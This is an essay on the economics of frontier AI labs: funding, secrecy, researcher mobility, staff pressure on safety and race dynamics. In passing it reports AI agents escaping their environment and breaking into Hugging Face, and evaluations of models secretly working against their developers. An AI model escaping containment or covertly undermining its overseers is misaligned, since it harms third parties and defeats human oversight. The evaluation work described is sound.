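**A shortage of money could lead a lab to cut safety first.** Customers notice quickly if a model gets slower or stops improving, but they may never notice that a lab ran fewer safety tests. There is no good evidence yet of how frontier labs behave when money is short, because the best-documented ones have been growing quickly.

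A lab short of cash would find it harder to ban customers who break its rules. If its compute bills are fixed, each ban lowers its revenue without much reducing its costs. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, though some of these violations probably had nothing to do with safety.

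**Investors could tie funding to milestones unrelated to safety.** There is direct evidence of such terms. Google has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion more, subject to revenue targets and to conditions in some of Anthropic's compute contracts. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) instead describes the Amazon milestones as amounts of compute that Amazon itself must deliver. The money does not depend on a safety test in either description.

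A delayed release could make Anthropic miss a revenue target, and Google could then postpone its payment. There is no sign that this risk has affected any safety decision. Anthropic has historically exceeded the targets, and the two offers together are worth less than a quarter of the funds it had available in September. The same terms would put much more pressure on a lab that needed the money to pay its suppliers.

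### Freedom from product deadlines

Supporters of the research model could argue that a lab with no product is under less pressure than this suggests. It has no launch date to meet, and it loses no revenue by spending another six months on safety. SSI's founders said at its launch that their business model would protect safety and security from short-term commercial pressure. This is an advantage over a lab that must earn $100 billion a year to pay for its compute, but SSI has published too little to show whether it spends more on safety as a result.

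But the investors who put billions of dollars into SSI expect it to become far more valuable, and they can refuse to provide more money if it does not. Voting control gives founders only limited protection from that pressure. Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder decisions, but they can't use those votes to make anybody buy new shares or lend the company money.

A research lab may also lose its financial independence when its research succeeds. A lab with $5 billion that spends $500 million a year looking for new methods can continue for ten years without a product. If it finds a promising method and spends $2.5 billion a year to scale it up, the same money lasts only two years. The lab must then find customers or raise more money from investors at about the time its models become capable enough to need careful testing.

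## What AI labs would keep secret

Safe Superintelligence has not made public the results that persuaded Nvidia to invest. A lab that discovers a better training method could keep it secret, patent it or publish it. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years, but the owner has to explain publicly how the invention works. A secret can last longer, but it is hard to sell because a buyer can't judge it without learning it. Publishing lets everyone use the method, but the lab gets the credit and nobody else can patent the method afterwards.

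Secrecy is no help if a rival makes the same discovery. *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* (2023) points out that a patent is most useful in this case. Independent discovery is a real risk for frontier labs, which often work on the same problems at the same time.

### How manufacturers protect their inventions

In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked 650 American research managers in 130 lines of business how well firms in their industry could protect new products and new processes. The managers rated each form of protection from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). In AI, a training method is a process and the model it produces is a product.

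| Form of protection | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Patents to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Patents to earn royalties | 3.31 | 3.75 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Being first | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Learning quickly from experience | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales and service | 4.55 | 5.59 |

Secrecy protects processes better than products because customers can take a product apart but rarely see how the firm made it. Product patents scored 6.5 in the drug industry and 3.4 in computers. Levin and colleagues thought this was because a court can easily check whether two molecules are identical, while showing that parts of two complicated systems work in the same way is much harder. A neural network is more like a complicated system than a molecule.

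*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reported a second survey, of 1,478 industrial laboratories in 1994. The laboratories estimated the share of their recent innovations for which each form of protection had been effective. For products, secrecy and being first to market each scored just over 50%, and patents ranked last among the main methods. For processes, secrecy ranked clearly first.

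Secrecy had become much more important since the earlier survey, though Cohen and colleagues did not know why. It had not been one of the two best ways to protect a product in any of the 33 industries they could compare, but by 1994 it was in the top two in 24 of them.

Neither survey covered AI, and the first left out companies without publicly traded shares. A start-up may value patents more, since it often has little else to sell. Firms' views of secrecy also depend on more than the technology. Japanese firms that were asked the same questions rated secrecy the least effective of the main methods.

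### Why patents suit training methods badly

Cohen and colleagues also asked firms why they had chosen not to patent a recent invention. The most common reason was that competitors could legally invent around the patent, and 24% said their main reason was the information a patent would disclose. Firms also can't easily tell when somebody is violating a process patent. A researcher at a chemical company said that if a process was difficult to police, the company would "take a second look before patenting".

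Patents on training methods are very hard to enforce. Suppose a lab patents a way of choosing training examples that halves the compute needed to train a model. A rival could read the patent, use the method in its own data centre and release a model that looks no different from one trained with twice the compute. The lab would have to suspect this and persuade a court to make the rival hand over its training records. The rival might also change the method just enough to avoid infringing the patent.

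Google obtained a US patent on the Transformer in 2019, but its competitors still used the architecture openly. The difficulty of detecting violations therefore can't be the only reason AI patents protect so little.

### From open papers to closed models

In the 2010s, the leading AI companies published most of their important methods. OpenAI held back its largest GPT-2 model for nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse, but it described how the model worked. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the main sources of its training data.

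OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, withheld the model's architecture, dataset construction, hardware, training compute and training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly.

Two years later, Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made researchers convince several colleagues before they could publish, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *On closed-door AI safety research*. Former researchers said the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad.

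Sutskever now runs a company that depends on new ideas, but he is no more open than before. In November 2025, he declined to explain how training might make models learn as efficiently as people. The Decoder quoted him as saying that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely".

By 2026, the leading American labs were publishing a lot about what their models could do but much less about how they had trained them. For example, OpenAI released figures on how well its models had predicted text over time, which Mowshowitz (2026) called "an excellent sign" in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company considers too commercially sensitive to share, even when they are relevant to safety.

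### What products reveal

A lab can hide how it trained a model, but it has to let customers use the model. A successful product shows rivals what is possible, which helps them decide what to research. Rivals can also collect the model's answers to many questions and train their own models to imitate those answers.

Imitating another lab's model can be very cheap. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford spent less than $500 on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and less than $100 on training a small Meta model with them. The result, Alpaca, behaved much like the OpenAI model on simple requests. But later that year, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al.) found that such models copied ChatGPT's style much better than its factual accuracy.

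Rivals may copy more of a model's abilities if they collect its responses on a larger scale. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A rival that copies a model this way gets some of its abilities without learning the method behind them, so it may have to wait for the developer's next model before it can improve again.

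Labs also want to protect the text a reasoning model writes while it works through a problem, because it is valuable training material for anyone who wants to copy the model. OpenAI hid this text from customers when it launched o1 in 2024, citing competitive advantage as one reason. The same text can show whether a model is planning to deceive its users, so outside safety researchers now need a lab's permission to see some of the most useful evidence about its models.

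### What publication costs a lab

The main argument for expecting more secrecy if ideas come to drive progress is that a lab whose main advantage is an idea loses that advantage by publishing it. Labs that lead mainly because of their compute risk less by publishing, since few rivals have the chips to use their ideas.

The earlier example of the $20 billion idea, which yields its value evenly over five years, shows how much is at stake. Suppose the lab could keep the idea secret for t years, after which it would share the remaining value equally with n rivals. If the lab publishes immediately instead, it loses, in billions of dollars,

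$$20 \times \frac{t}{5} \times \frac{n}{n+1}$$

The first fraction is the part of the five years that the lab would have had to itself. The second is the share of the value that rivals take once they know the idea.

| Rivals able to use the idea | Secret would last 4 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | $0.7 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| 3 | $1 billion | $3 billion | $6 billion |
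| 9 | $1.2 billion | $3.6 billion | $7.2 billion |

If publishing brought a lab with three rivals $1 billion in other benefits, such as easier recruitment, the lab should publish any idea it could keep secret for less than four months. DeepSeek took about that long to release a model comparable to o1.

Most of the cost of openness comes from the first few rivals. With a one-year secret, going from no rivals to three costs the lab $3 billion, while going from three to nine costs only another $0.6 billion. The need for compute therefore makes openness cheap only if almost nobody else has enough compute.

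### Why secrecy grew during scaling

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both became more secretive while labs were scaling, although the simple version of the argument implies that labs would have been fairly open in those years. Labs did publish some valuable findings. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of 2022 showed every competitor how to get more from its compute.

Competition is the most likely explanation. When Google published the Transformer in 2017, hardly anyone was selling large language models, so it had little to lose. By 2023, several companies had the compute to use a new method and a fast-growing market to sell the results in. Either the added rivals or the larger market would give a lab more to lose by publishing.

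OpenAI's report also withheld facts about scale, such as GPT-4's size. These facts are useful to a rival that can already afford a large training run. Most research compute goes to work other than the final run, and knowing what worked for OpenAI could spare the rival many failed experiments.

Labs can therefore become secretive without a shift towards basic research. If the shift happened, they would already be hiding most of their best training methods, so it might add fairly little secrecy. The added secrecy would probably most affect general findings about how neural networks learn, which labs have had less commercial reason to hide.

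Labs also have good reasons to publish. Researchers build their careers on papers, so a lab that forbids publishing may find it harder to hire. Outsiders can improve a published idea without the lab paying them. In 2022, for example, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere published FlashAttention, a faster way of running the central calculation in the Transformer, which Google had published.

DeepSeek does not fit the main argument well. It had much less compute than the leading American labs, but in January 2025 it published the trained parameters of its reasoning model and a description of its training method. A company that is catching up may gain more in reputation and users by publishing than it loses by helping the leaders. So even if progress depended mainly on new ideas, some labs might publish their work while the leaders kept theirs secret.

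### What secrecy does to safety research

Publishing a safety finding can reveal a training method. Suppose a lab discovers a way of grading its models' work that makes them learn much faster but also teaches them to hide their mistakes. To warn other labs usefully, the lab would have to describe the grading, and they could then use it to speed up their own training.

*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests less innocent reasons for withholding such findings. A lab might want to be known as the only safe one. It might also have found a safety technique that it considers too expensive, and not want to be asked why it doesn't use it. But the post is speculative in places, and it attributes most unpublished safety work to ordinary causes such as lack of time.

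Researchers give different accounts of how openly labs publish safety research. One OpenAI researcher said the company published most of its work relevant to catastrophic risk, while Steven Adler, a former employee, described resistance to research that drew attention to such risks. An Anthropic researcher said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything.

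The self-driving car industry provides better evidence. Researchers who interviewed people in that industry in 2025 found that companies were reluctant to share crash data because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Something similar could happen in AI if customers or regulators began to demand proof of safety.

Labs that don't share their findings have to repeat each other's work. If four labs each spend $30 million discovering the same way to stop a model from cheating, together they spend $120 million on a result that one lab could have found for $30 million. Some repetition is useful, because a lab that has developed a technique itself is likely to understand it better. But safety researchers are scarce, and teams can't work on something new while they are repeating a finding.

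Labs may avoid sharing for legal as well as commercial reasons. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may discourage them from cooperating. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and both joined Google and Microsoft in an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. The agreement does not appear to cover techniques for making models safer, which are more likely to reveal a lab's training methods.

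### Outside evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing shortly before a model's release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught several recent incidents, which began much earlier in development. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, where they can examine information that the labs will not publish.

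Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace in its offices in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can require them to remove sensitive information, but METR can disclose that it did so and say whether its findings depended on that information.

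How much METR could publish seems to have depended on the question it was studying. Early in 2026, it examined the risk that AI agents inside four companies, including Anthropic, might act against their developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. But Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The comparison is rough because the studies were different, but it suggests that secrecy limits public evidence most when a safety question closely involves a lab's research methods. Such questions could become more common if progress is driven by new ideas.

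According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's August risk report left out how close AI was to doubling the pace of the company's research. It said that AI was speeding up the research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. The omission matters because twice the earlier pace is part of the company's own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

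OpenAI had been stricter. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account of METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
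| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, without payment; one public report |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

OpenAI can ask these assessors to remove confidential information and to delay publication. According to Mowshowitz, it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

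Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a more important limit. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models, even though a lab's internal models may be more capable than anything it has released. The full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company will see the evidence.

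OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the company's new safety programme falls far short of this. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's study, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion.

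These programmes give a few outsiders a much better view of the labs, but everyone else has to trust those outsiders' judgement. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that this is a poor basis for safety standards because the science is too new to have settled methods that an auditor could apply. Other researchers need to see the evidence to work out what good methods would be.

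### Secrecy and dangerous capabilities

Secrecy can also protect the public. If a new method let a small group train a model capable of serious cyberattacks with a hundredth of the usual compute, publishing the method would help criminals as well as researchers.

Some historical evidence suggests that secrecy slows the spread of ideas. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019) summarises a study by the economist Daniel Gross of more than 11,000 secrecy orders that the US patent office issued between 1940 and 1945. The government lifted most of the orders when the war ended, so secret patents filed in 1940 had usually been secret for longer than those filed in 1945. The 1945 patents received 15% more citations. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and labs can't enforce secrecy as strictly as a wartime government. If secrecy at labs did delay the spread of ideas, it would also slow down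 safety researchers who could have used them.

Keeping a method secret limits misuse most when the method reduces the need for compute, because few criminals could afford to use one that requires enormous training runs. Large labs also have the most commercial reason to hide these compute-saving methods, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab is keeping one secret for public safety or for profit.

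Hiding a dangerous method gives other people time to prepare only if they know about the danger. A lab that had found a cheap way to train models for cyberattacks could keep the method secret and still warn software companies about what such models can do. But its rivals would also learn from the warning that the method was worth looking for.

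## How researchers would move, and what influence they would have

A lab can leave a training method out of its papers, but the people who developed it can still take it to their next job. They also know a great deal that nobody has written down, such as which settings failed and which small experiments gave misleading results. Economists call this tacit knowledge. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), the most sought-after researchers also bring judgement about which ideas to pursue and can recruit other leading scientists.

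### What a researcher's knowledge is worth

In the earlier example of the $20 billion idea, suppose only one researcher fully understands the method and one rival could use it. The lab could keep the method secret for a year if the researcher stayed. If the researcher joins the rival immediately, the lab loses $2 billion and the rival gains about as much. Either company would do better to pay the researcher almost $2 billion than to let them work for the other.

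If ten people understood the method, the rival could hire whichever one asked for the least money, and the lab would have to keep all ten to protect the secret. None of them could demand close to $2 billion. A lab that tells only a few people about a method to prevent leaks therefore makes those few more expensive to keep.

Some researchers will do better by starting a company. A lab may not give them enough compute to test an idea, or a large enough share of the profits if the idea works. Sina's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the venture capital firm Leonis Capital, describes the funding of neolabs as an auction of researchers. Leonis estimates that only a few thousand people in the world could credibly lead a training run close to the frontier. Founders also risk less than they seem to, because a larger company may buy a failed neolab for its team.

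### Non-compete agreements

An employer can try to keep its ideas with a non-compete agreement, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor for some time after they leave. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, *Section 16600* (2024) of the Business and Professions Code voids these agreements in employment contracts "no matter how narrowly tailored", with a few exceptions.

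*Job Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischmann and Rebitzer, 2005) found that college-educated men in California's computer industry changed jobs more often than those in computer clusters elsewhere. But Californians in other industries didn't move more often than their counterparts in other states, so California's refusal to enforce noncompete agreements can't be the whole explanation.

Michigan provides a better test, because it changed its rule apparently by accident. A 1905 law had banned non-competes there, and the legislature repealed it in 1985 as part of a general antitrust reform. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis never mentioned non-competes as a reason for the reform. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, used patents to follow 98,468 inventors in Michigan and ten other states that did not enforce non-competes.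 They counted a move when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer, and compared the change in Michigan with the change elsewhere:

$$\frac{M_{\text{after}} / M_{\text{before}}}{O_{\text{after}} / O_{\text{before}}} \approx 0.802$$

Enforcing non-compete agreements in Michigan reduced job moves among inventors outside the car industry by about 19.8% relative to other states, after adjustments for industry, firm size and other differences. The effect was larger for inventors who specialised in a narrow field or whose work built mainly on their own employer's patents. It would probably also be larger for researchers whose expertise is in training one lab's models.

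The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Patent records don't show jobs an inventor held between two inventions, and moves in Michigan fell only relative to the other states, where moves were becoming more common. The published version of the study, *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, also found that enforcing non-competes reduced mobility, especially among specialists.

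Non-competes can encourage firms to invest in research by letting them keep more of what they discover. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, found that stricter enforcement led firms to invest more in research and development but also led to fewer patents. They attribute the drop in patents partly to knowledge spreading more slowly when inventors can't move.

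Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, can use non-competes. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes terms that keep some senior researchers out of the industry for a year on full pay. That is three times as long as DeepSeek took to release a model comparable to o1, so much of a researcher's knowledge could be out of date before they can work elsewhere. The wait also weakens a researcher's threat to quit in an argument with managers.

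### Pay and the freedom to publish

Some researchers will accept lower pay in exchange for scientific freedom. The economist Scott Stern studied this in 2004, and Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, sets out his model:

$$w = \gamma\beta_0 + \gamma(\varphi\beta_s - \alpha_s)S$$

Here w is the wage and γ is the scientist's ability. S is 1 if the employer lets scientists take part in open science and 0 if it does not. Open science may make scientists more productive by βₛ, and they receive a share φ of that gain as higher pay. But they also value being free to take part, by αₛ, and will accept lower pay for it. Open employers pay lower wages if αₛ is larger than φβₛ.

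Stern compared different job offers made to the same person, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, which would make a simple comparison of salaries misleading. The data covered 164 offers to 66 biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral positions. Science-oriented employers offered an estimated 17% less (a coefficient of −0.19 on the logarithm of salary, which Williams describes as a discount of about 20%). The results were similar for jobs outside universities.

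This is a small sample of young biologists, and individuals differ widely from the average. *The Price of Silence*, based on a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that some would give up publishing without any compensation. Those who wanted to publish mainly to improve their job prospects asked for less compensation than those who wanted to advance knowledge. More able scientists asked for more.

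If AI researchers have similar preferences, a lab that becomes more secretive will have to pay more or lose some staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the data company Zeki that seem consistent with this. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left. In the third quarter of 2026, it hired only about 2. Over the same period, DeepMind had tightened its rules on publication, and some staff disliked the shift from open-ended science to products.

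But secrecy can't be the main reason. Anthropic also withholds its training methods, yet it hired 22 people for each one who left and was the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind. Staff told Nolan that competitors' cash offers and shares in companies about to go public had also drawn people away.

### Hiring offers and new companies

Meta's 2025 hiring campaign showed how much companies would pay for researchers. In June, Sam Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an interest in making a competitor look desperate. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people had received such offers and that the money was not all a signing bonus. The New York Times later reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, received a package of about $250 million over four years. In the $20 billion example,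 a rival would recover that $250 million if hiring the researcher got it the idea about six weeks sooner.

Daniel Gross, the co-founder and chief executive of Safe Superintelligence (SSI), joined Meta's new superintelligence laboratory the same summer, SiliconANGLE reports. Meta was able to hire him even though SSI had no product to distract its founders. Ilya Sutskever stayed, and Nvidia invested in SSI a year later, so investors may have cared more about who led the research than who ran the business.

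In 2024, Google paid more than $2 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, and part of his start-up team. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's work on proteins, left for Anthropic the same week.

Other senior researchers founded neolabs. The details in the table come from Nolan, Rojas's *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (2026), and a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*.

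| Neolab | Founders or leaders | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo | $1.1 billion in its first round |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, and three colleagues | A reported $1.2 billion |
| Mirendil | Behnam Neyshabur, a former DeepMind team leader, is chief executive | $200 million in June and $1 billion in November |

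### Trade-secret suits

Employers in California can still sue if a departing researcher takes confidential information. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that lawyers see more AI companies filing such suits, partly because the companies have few other ways to protect their technology.

These suits are hard to win if the company can't show what its competitor received. Elon Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its secrets through former employees. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed the case because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to take the secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI had already revised its complaint once and that the judge did not allow another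 revision. Proof is harder to find when a researcher simply remembers why an experiment failed, because that leaves no record the way copying a file does.

Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, names two former employees and concerns consumer devices rather than training methods. OpenAI countersued on 27 November. It says 400 people have left Apple to join it and accuses Apple of trying to intimidate others who might leave (Inquisitr, *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*, 2026). Apple denies the counterclaims and says OpenAI is under orders to stop using Apple's confidential information. Even a suit that fails could discourage researchers from moving, since few people want to spend years in court with a former employer.

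### Whether staff can press labs on safety

If a few researchers are worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a lab, they could threaten to leave unless it took more care with safety. Staff have tried to influence OpenAI and Anthropic several times, with mixed results.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal left the board.

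Employees can force a lab to change course if nearly all of them act together and another company with plenty of compute is ready to employ them. But OpenAI's employees were not asking for more safety when they demanded Altman's return. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Many employees also had a financial stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

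In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI systems more capable than people. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get compute and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into security, monitoring and safety. The company dissolved the team and reassigned its remaining members, though its board set up a new safety committee. Leike went to Anthropic to do similar work.

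Former staff had more success with a narrower demand. OpenAI had told departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. It dropped these terms within days of a Vox report in May 2024. OpenAI gave up little by dropping them and ended a public embarrassment, whereas the compute that Leike's team wanted was also useful for building products.

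*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

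OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company said staff pressure had caused these changes, and neither agreed to stop training. OpenAI had also paused some frontier development earlier in the year, but Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* attributes the pause to an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face.

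An older case at Google is some evidence that staff can win on a specific issue. In 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a petition against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google did not renew it. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025. By summer 2026, DeepMind was in a very public dispute with its own staff over defence contracts, according to Fortune (2026).

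### Why the threat to leave may be weak

A lab will compare what it would lose from departures with what it would lose by giving in. Suppose staff demand a three-month delay that would cost the lab an amount D. Each departure would cost the lab v, and new hires would make up a fraction r of the loss. The number of departures that would cost as much as the delay is

$$n = \frac{D}{v(1-r)}$$

In the earlier example, delaying a release cost $2 billion for a lab with flexible compute and $4 billion for a lab with fixed contracts. The results below assume that each researcher is worth $300 million.

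| Situation | Delay costs $2 billion | Delay costs $4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The lab can't replace those who leave | 7 departures | 13 departures |
| New hires make up two thirds of the loss | 20 | 40 |
| The same, but AI agents have cut each researcher's value by 90% | 200 | 400 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why replacement matters. Anthropic's hiring suggests that a popular lab can fill most positions quickly, though perhaps not those of its best researchers. The replacements may also care less about safety than the people who left. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that an organisation can lose its most effective critics when leaving is easy, because those who care most about its quality are often the first to go. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in 2026 and accused both labs of "gambling with our lives", the company's head of alignment science,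 Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed about the danger but stayed, so he can still argue for caution inside the company.

Researchers' shares give them a reason not to press their lab too hard. Someone with $20 million of a lab's stock would lose $1 million if a delay lowered its price by 5%. But once a lab goes public, staff can sell their shares and may become rich enough to resign. Anthropic's listing could therefore make some of its researchers more independent.

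A researcher who leaves over safety may also add to the competition. Someone who needs a lot of compute has few places to go except another frontier lab or a well-funded neolab, and a new company gives the existing labs one more rival.

### If compute replaces researchers

Researchers have influence because few people can lead a frontier training run, and investors can't add more of them as quickly as they can buy chips. If AI agents could do most of the research, a lab could respond to a walkout by giving the agents more compute. Managers would then have less to fear from researchers' objections, and whoever decides how to use the chips would gain more control over research.

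Agents have improved at choosing experiments, but they still do poorly on complete research projects. Axios notes that labs place extraordinary value on a tiny number of people even as they try to automate research. Those people could become more influential for a while, because one good decision can direct the work of thousands of agents. But there would also be fewer of them, and a lab could much more easily keep a dozen people happy with money than satisfy several hundred who wanted a safer policy.

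Researchers would keep some influence under automation, because an employee who sees a serious danger can tell regulators or the public about it. That information matters even if the lab could easily replace the employee. The terms that labs set for departing staff therefore become more important as automation advances, since fewer people would be in a position to notice that something had gone wrong.

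## Whether AI labs would race harder

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow the automation of AI research. The signatories thought labs could not do this alone, because each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its work.

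Economists have studied races to invent things since the 1970s, and several recent models add the risk that the winning technology causes a disaster. Together, this work gives some idea of whether labs would face more or less pressure to race if progress depended on new ideas.

### Races for an unpredictable discovery

In the model that Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, proposed, each firm decides at the start how much to spend on research. The spending buys it a fixed chance per month of making a discovery, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. If the firms' monthly chances are h₁, h₂ and so on up to hₙ, firm i wins with probability

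$$\frac{h_i}{h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_n}$$

and the average wait until somebody succeeds is 1 divided by the same sum.

Suppose two labs compete for the $20 billion idea from the earlier examples, and each has a 4% chance per month of finding it. Each lab has a 50% chance of finding it first, and the average wait for the discovery is 12.5 months. If one lab raised its monthly chance to 6%, it would find the idea first 60% of the time, and the average wait would fall to 10 months.

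A third lab would change how much the others want to spend. Suppose that a lab must spend four times as much to double its monthly chance, and ignore the cost of waiting. When every lab has chosen the best response to the others, each of n labs spends, in billions of dollars,

$$20 \times \frac{n-1}{2n^2}$$

| | Two labs | Three labs |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per lab | $2.5 billion | $2.2 billion |
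| Total spending | $5.0 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Each lab's chance of discovery per month | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Average wait for the discovery | 12.5 months | 8.8 months |
| Each lab's chance of winning | 50% | 33% |
| Cost to one lab of a three-month pause | $1.1 billion | $1.4 billion |

Loury found the same pattern more generally. With more competitors, each firm spends less but the discovery comes sooner. Firms also spend more than would be best for them as a group, because each ignores how its own success hurts the others' chances.

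The last row of the table matters most for safety. If one of two labs stops its research for three months to run tests, there is an 11% chance that its rival makes the discovery in that time. If the rival doesn't, the two labs are again equally likely to win. The pause therefore lowers the lab's chance of winning from 50% to about 44%. With a third lab in the race, a pause lowers that chance by more, even though each lab spends less.

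### Races with a visible leader

Nobody can be ahead in Loury's race, because only a firm's current chance of success matters. In a race to scale up, a lab can get ahead because chips, data and engineering experience accumulate, and it can estimate roughly when it will reach a given level of performance. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) surveys models of this kind, in which a firm is certain to succeed once its total research passes some threshold. In these models, firms compete hardest when they are close together, and a firm that falls far enough behind may give up because the leader can always respond to any attempt to catch up.

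In such a race, the cost of a pause depends on a lab's position. Suppose two labs are scaling up the same method, and the first to finish gets $20 billion. A lab that is six months ahead can spend three months on safety tests and still win, without losing any sales. If the labs are level, a three-month pause eliminates a lab's 50% chance of winning, which is worth $10 billion. The same pause cost $1.1 billion in the unpredictable race between two labs.

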